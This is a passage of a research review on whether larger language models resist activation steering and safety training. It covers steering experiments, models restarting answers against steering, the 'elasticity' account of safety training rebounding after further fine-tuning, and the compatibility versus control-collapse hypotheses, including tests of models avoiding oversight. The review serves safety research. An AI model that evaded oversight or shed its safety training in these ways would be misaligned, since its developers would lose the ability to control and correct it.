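*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, covers the largest set of concepts and also reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. The researchers tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they trained an algorithm to distinguish a model's activations on 100 prompts about conspiracies from those on 100 other prompts. These concepts are mostly matters of style and attitude, so the result is relevant to personas. But the claim doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of model generation.

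An informal experiment found the opposite for facts. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The author gradually increased the steering strength and used five simple coding questions to check whether the model still worked. Smaller models answered "owl" before they broke down, but the larger ones became incoherent first, so no strength worked on them. Trying the whole range of strengths avoids the problem with raw units, and the result is what the stronger-priors explanation predicts. In the comments, the author suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers.

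However, the vector came from a single pair of words in one sentence, and a poor vector could fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the model's knowledge. One commenter tried another steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

Other results vary too much by model and method to support a general rule about size. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered which software tool a model chose. On a list of made-up tools, this worked 81% to 100% of the time in post-trained models with at least 4 billion parameters and 27% to 92% in smaller ones, but the largest weren't always the best. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many didn't improve at all. One of the methods, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different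 layers to favour true answers. It raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32% in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, but did nothing for Llama 2 at the same size or for Llama 3 at either 8 or 70 billion.

### Models that correct themselves

Steering can also work at first and then stop working. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for explanations while steering them towards unrelated subjects. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while pushing its activations towards the topic of body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a better answer.

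The vectors came from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each feature, the researchers chose a strength at which the first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. This adjusts for how sensitive each model is, which a raw coefficient doesn't. A judge model then divided each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored them. The headline measure was:

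Successful self-correction = share of responses that restart × share of restarts that improve

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses. About half of those restarts improved the answer, which is 3.8% of all its responses, or roughly 185 of 4,877. The other four models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, all stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

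The effect is real but small. Even the 70-billion-parameter model made no successful explicit correction in about 96% of responses. Some improvements were also only partial, such as the corrected answer about probability, which scored 75 but still brought in Snell's law, which describes how light bends. However, the measure doesn't count cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so.

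The evidence that self-correction increases with model size is weak. Self-correction was rare in all three Gemma models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the evidence depends on a single large Llama model. That model was also steered earlier, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48% to 62% for the others, which left it more layers to recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

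A model also doesn't need to detect tampering to restart its answer. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved it. The model therefore seems to notice the mistake mostly by reading the text so far, and steering makes that harder. The on-topic text already written accounted for only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else also helped the model stay on topic.

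Telling Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. The number of restarts rose more in larger models. A model that returns to the question is resisting the steering by following the prompt. That would be a problem for a developer who relies on steering as a safeguard, but it isn't evidence that larger models are less controllable overall.

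### Why later training can undo post-training

Further training could change the priors that steering may have to compete with, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such changes don't hold well. They use *elasticity* to mean a model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further, even on a small amount of data.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset best. There is far more pretraining data than post-training data,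 so pretraining data influences the model more.

Now add a small third collection, such as examples of unsafe answers. The model compresses both older collections slightly worse, but the smaller one suffers far more:

Rate of loss on post-training data ∝ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

k = size of pretraining data / size of post-training data

If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data, the effects of post-training should wear away on the order of 100,000 times faster than those of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

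The proof assumes that tokens are zeros and ones, that the collections are distinct and independent, and that the patterns in each follow a *Pareto distribution*, with a few common patterns and many rare ones. It also assumes that larger models capture longer sequences perfectly. The researchers consider the Pareto assumption the theory's main weakness. A more serious problem may be that the proof treats all the data as one pool, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, post-training comes last, and a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour far out of proportion to their share of the data.

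The formula includes the sizes of the datasets but not the number of parameters, so the claim that elasticity grows with model size is based on experiments.

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training began the negative training with higher scores for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The researchers call this *rebound*. When they compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same happened with a small Llama-style model as its pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

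These results don't show that larger models are harder to train, since the larger models changed more quickly when the negative training began. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to pretraining, but larger models may instead learn from fewer examples, including bad ones. Training on negative data can't distinguish between these explanations, because it moves the model in the same direction as the supposed rebound.

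Another of their experiments tests resistance more directly. They saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and compared how easily it learned to imitate an earlier or a later version of itself. Imitating the earlier version was always easier, which is consistent with elasticity. But the difference didn't grow with model size. In five of the nine comparisons between Llama 2 models, it was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 13 billion.

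### A later test of rebound

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the rebound experiment and added the missing control. After safety training, they trained some models on unsafe answers and others on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models trained on Alpaca also became less safe, so rebound isn't only a result of learning from bad examples.

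They also ran the experiment in reverse, teaching models harmful behaviour first and then training them on harmless data. The harmful behaviour disappeared within a few steps. Rebound can therefore help developers, because harmful training can be as easy to undo as harmless training.

In their theory, the pull back depends on how narrow the model's learned answers are. In the simplest case, narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens:

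Narrowness = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If every safe answer begins with the same word, narrowness is 1. If ten openings are equally likely, narrowness is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the pull away from safe answers is a tenth as strong. To test this, the researchers made four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started out equally safe but lost that safety faster, whether the later training data was unsafe or unrelated. A developer can therefore reduce rebound by varying the training examples, without changing the model's size or pretraining.

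Huang, Chen and Dong also brought models back to roughly their original scores and then repeated the first round of training. Models that had trained longer in the first round relearned faster, so some effect of that training had remained. A simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this. All their models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and they didn't compare sizes, so the claim that rebound grows with size still depends on the three Qwen models.

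*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples. It suggests that a model reverts most readily when trained on examples whose answers are far from what it would have predicted. If so, developers could limit this reversion by choosing which examples to train on.

Large models seem to change quite readily when researchers train them with more care. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English text, then French, then German, while mixing in older data. Larger models adapted best and kept what they had already learned. Targeted training also gave Qwen3-32B control over its reasoning and taught the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to follow passages that contradicted its memory. The evidence for elasticity concerns how long such changes survive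 the next round of training, which neither the Qwen3 study nor the PaLM study tested.

### Compatibility and control collapse

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes the wider disagreement as two hypotheses. *Compatibility* means high capability doesn't imply low steerability, so a system could be far more capable than people and still respond to control. *Control collapse* means that as models become more capable and act more independently, methods that once suppressed a bad behaviour stop working or become unreliable.

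One capable and controllable model is enough to show that capability and control are compatible, but control could still collapse in later models or under a different kind of training. A decline in one model family wouldn't show that they are incompatible either, because better training might prevent it.

Hoscilowicz tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters by adding a short passage to the prompt that either encouraged or discouraged unwanted behaviours, such as avoiding oversight. Both sizes responded strongly. Post-trained models responded more than base models, as expected if post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Switching between the two passages changed behaviour more in the larger instruction-tuned model than in the smaller one, but slightly less in the larger reasoning model than in the smaller one. For both kinds, the larger model showed less unwanted behaviour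 than the smaller one when told to avoid it.

That favours compatibility over this range of sizes, although the test had only 76 scenarios and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The test also used only prompts and single replies, whereas control collapse is mainly a prediction about agents that act over long periods.

Hoscilowicz also separates control by a model's developer from control by an attacker. Someone who downloads a model's weights can steer or retrain it with the developer's methods, so a model that responds well to steering and retraining isn't necessarily safer. The same distinction applies to rebound. A large model that quickly loses its safety training is harder for its developer to keep in one state because other people can easily change it.
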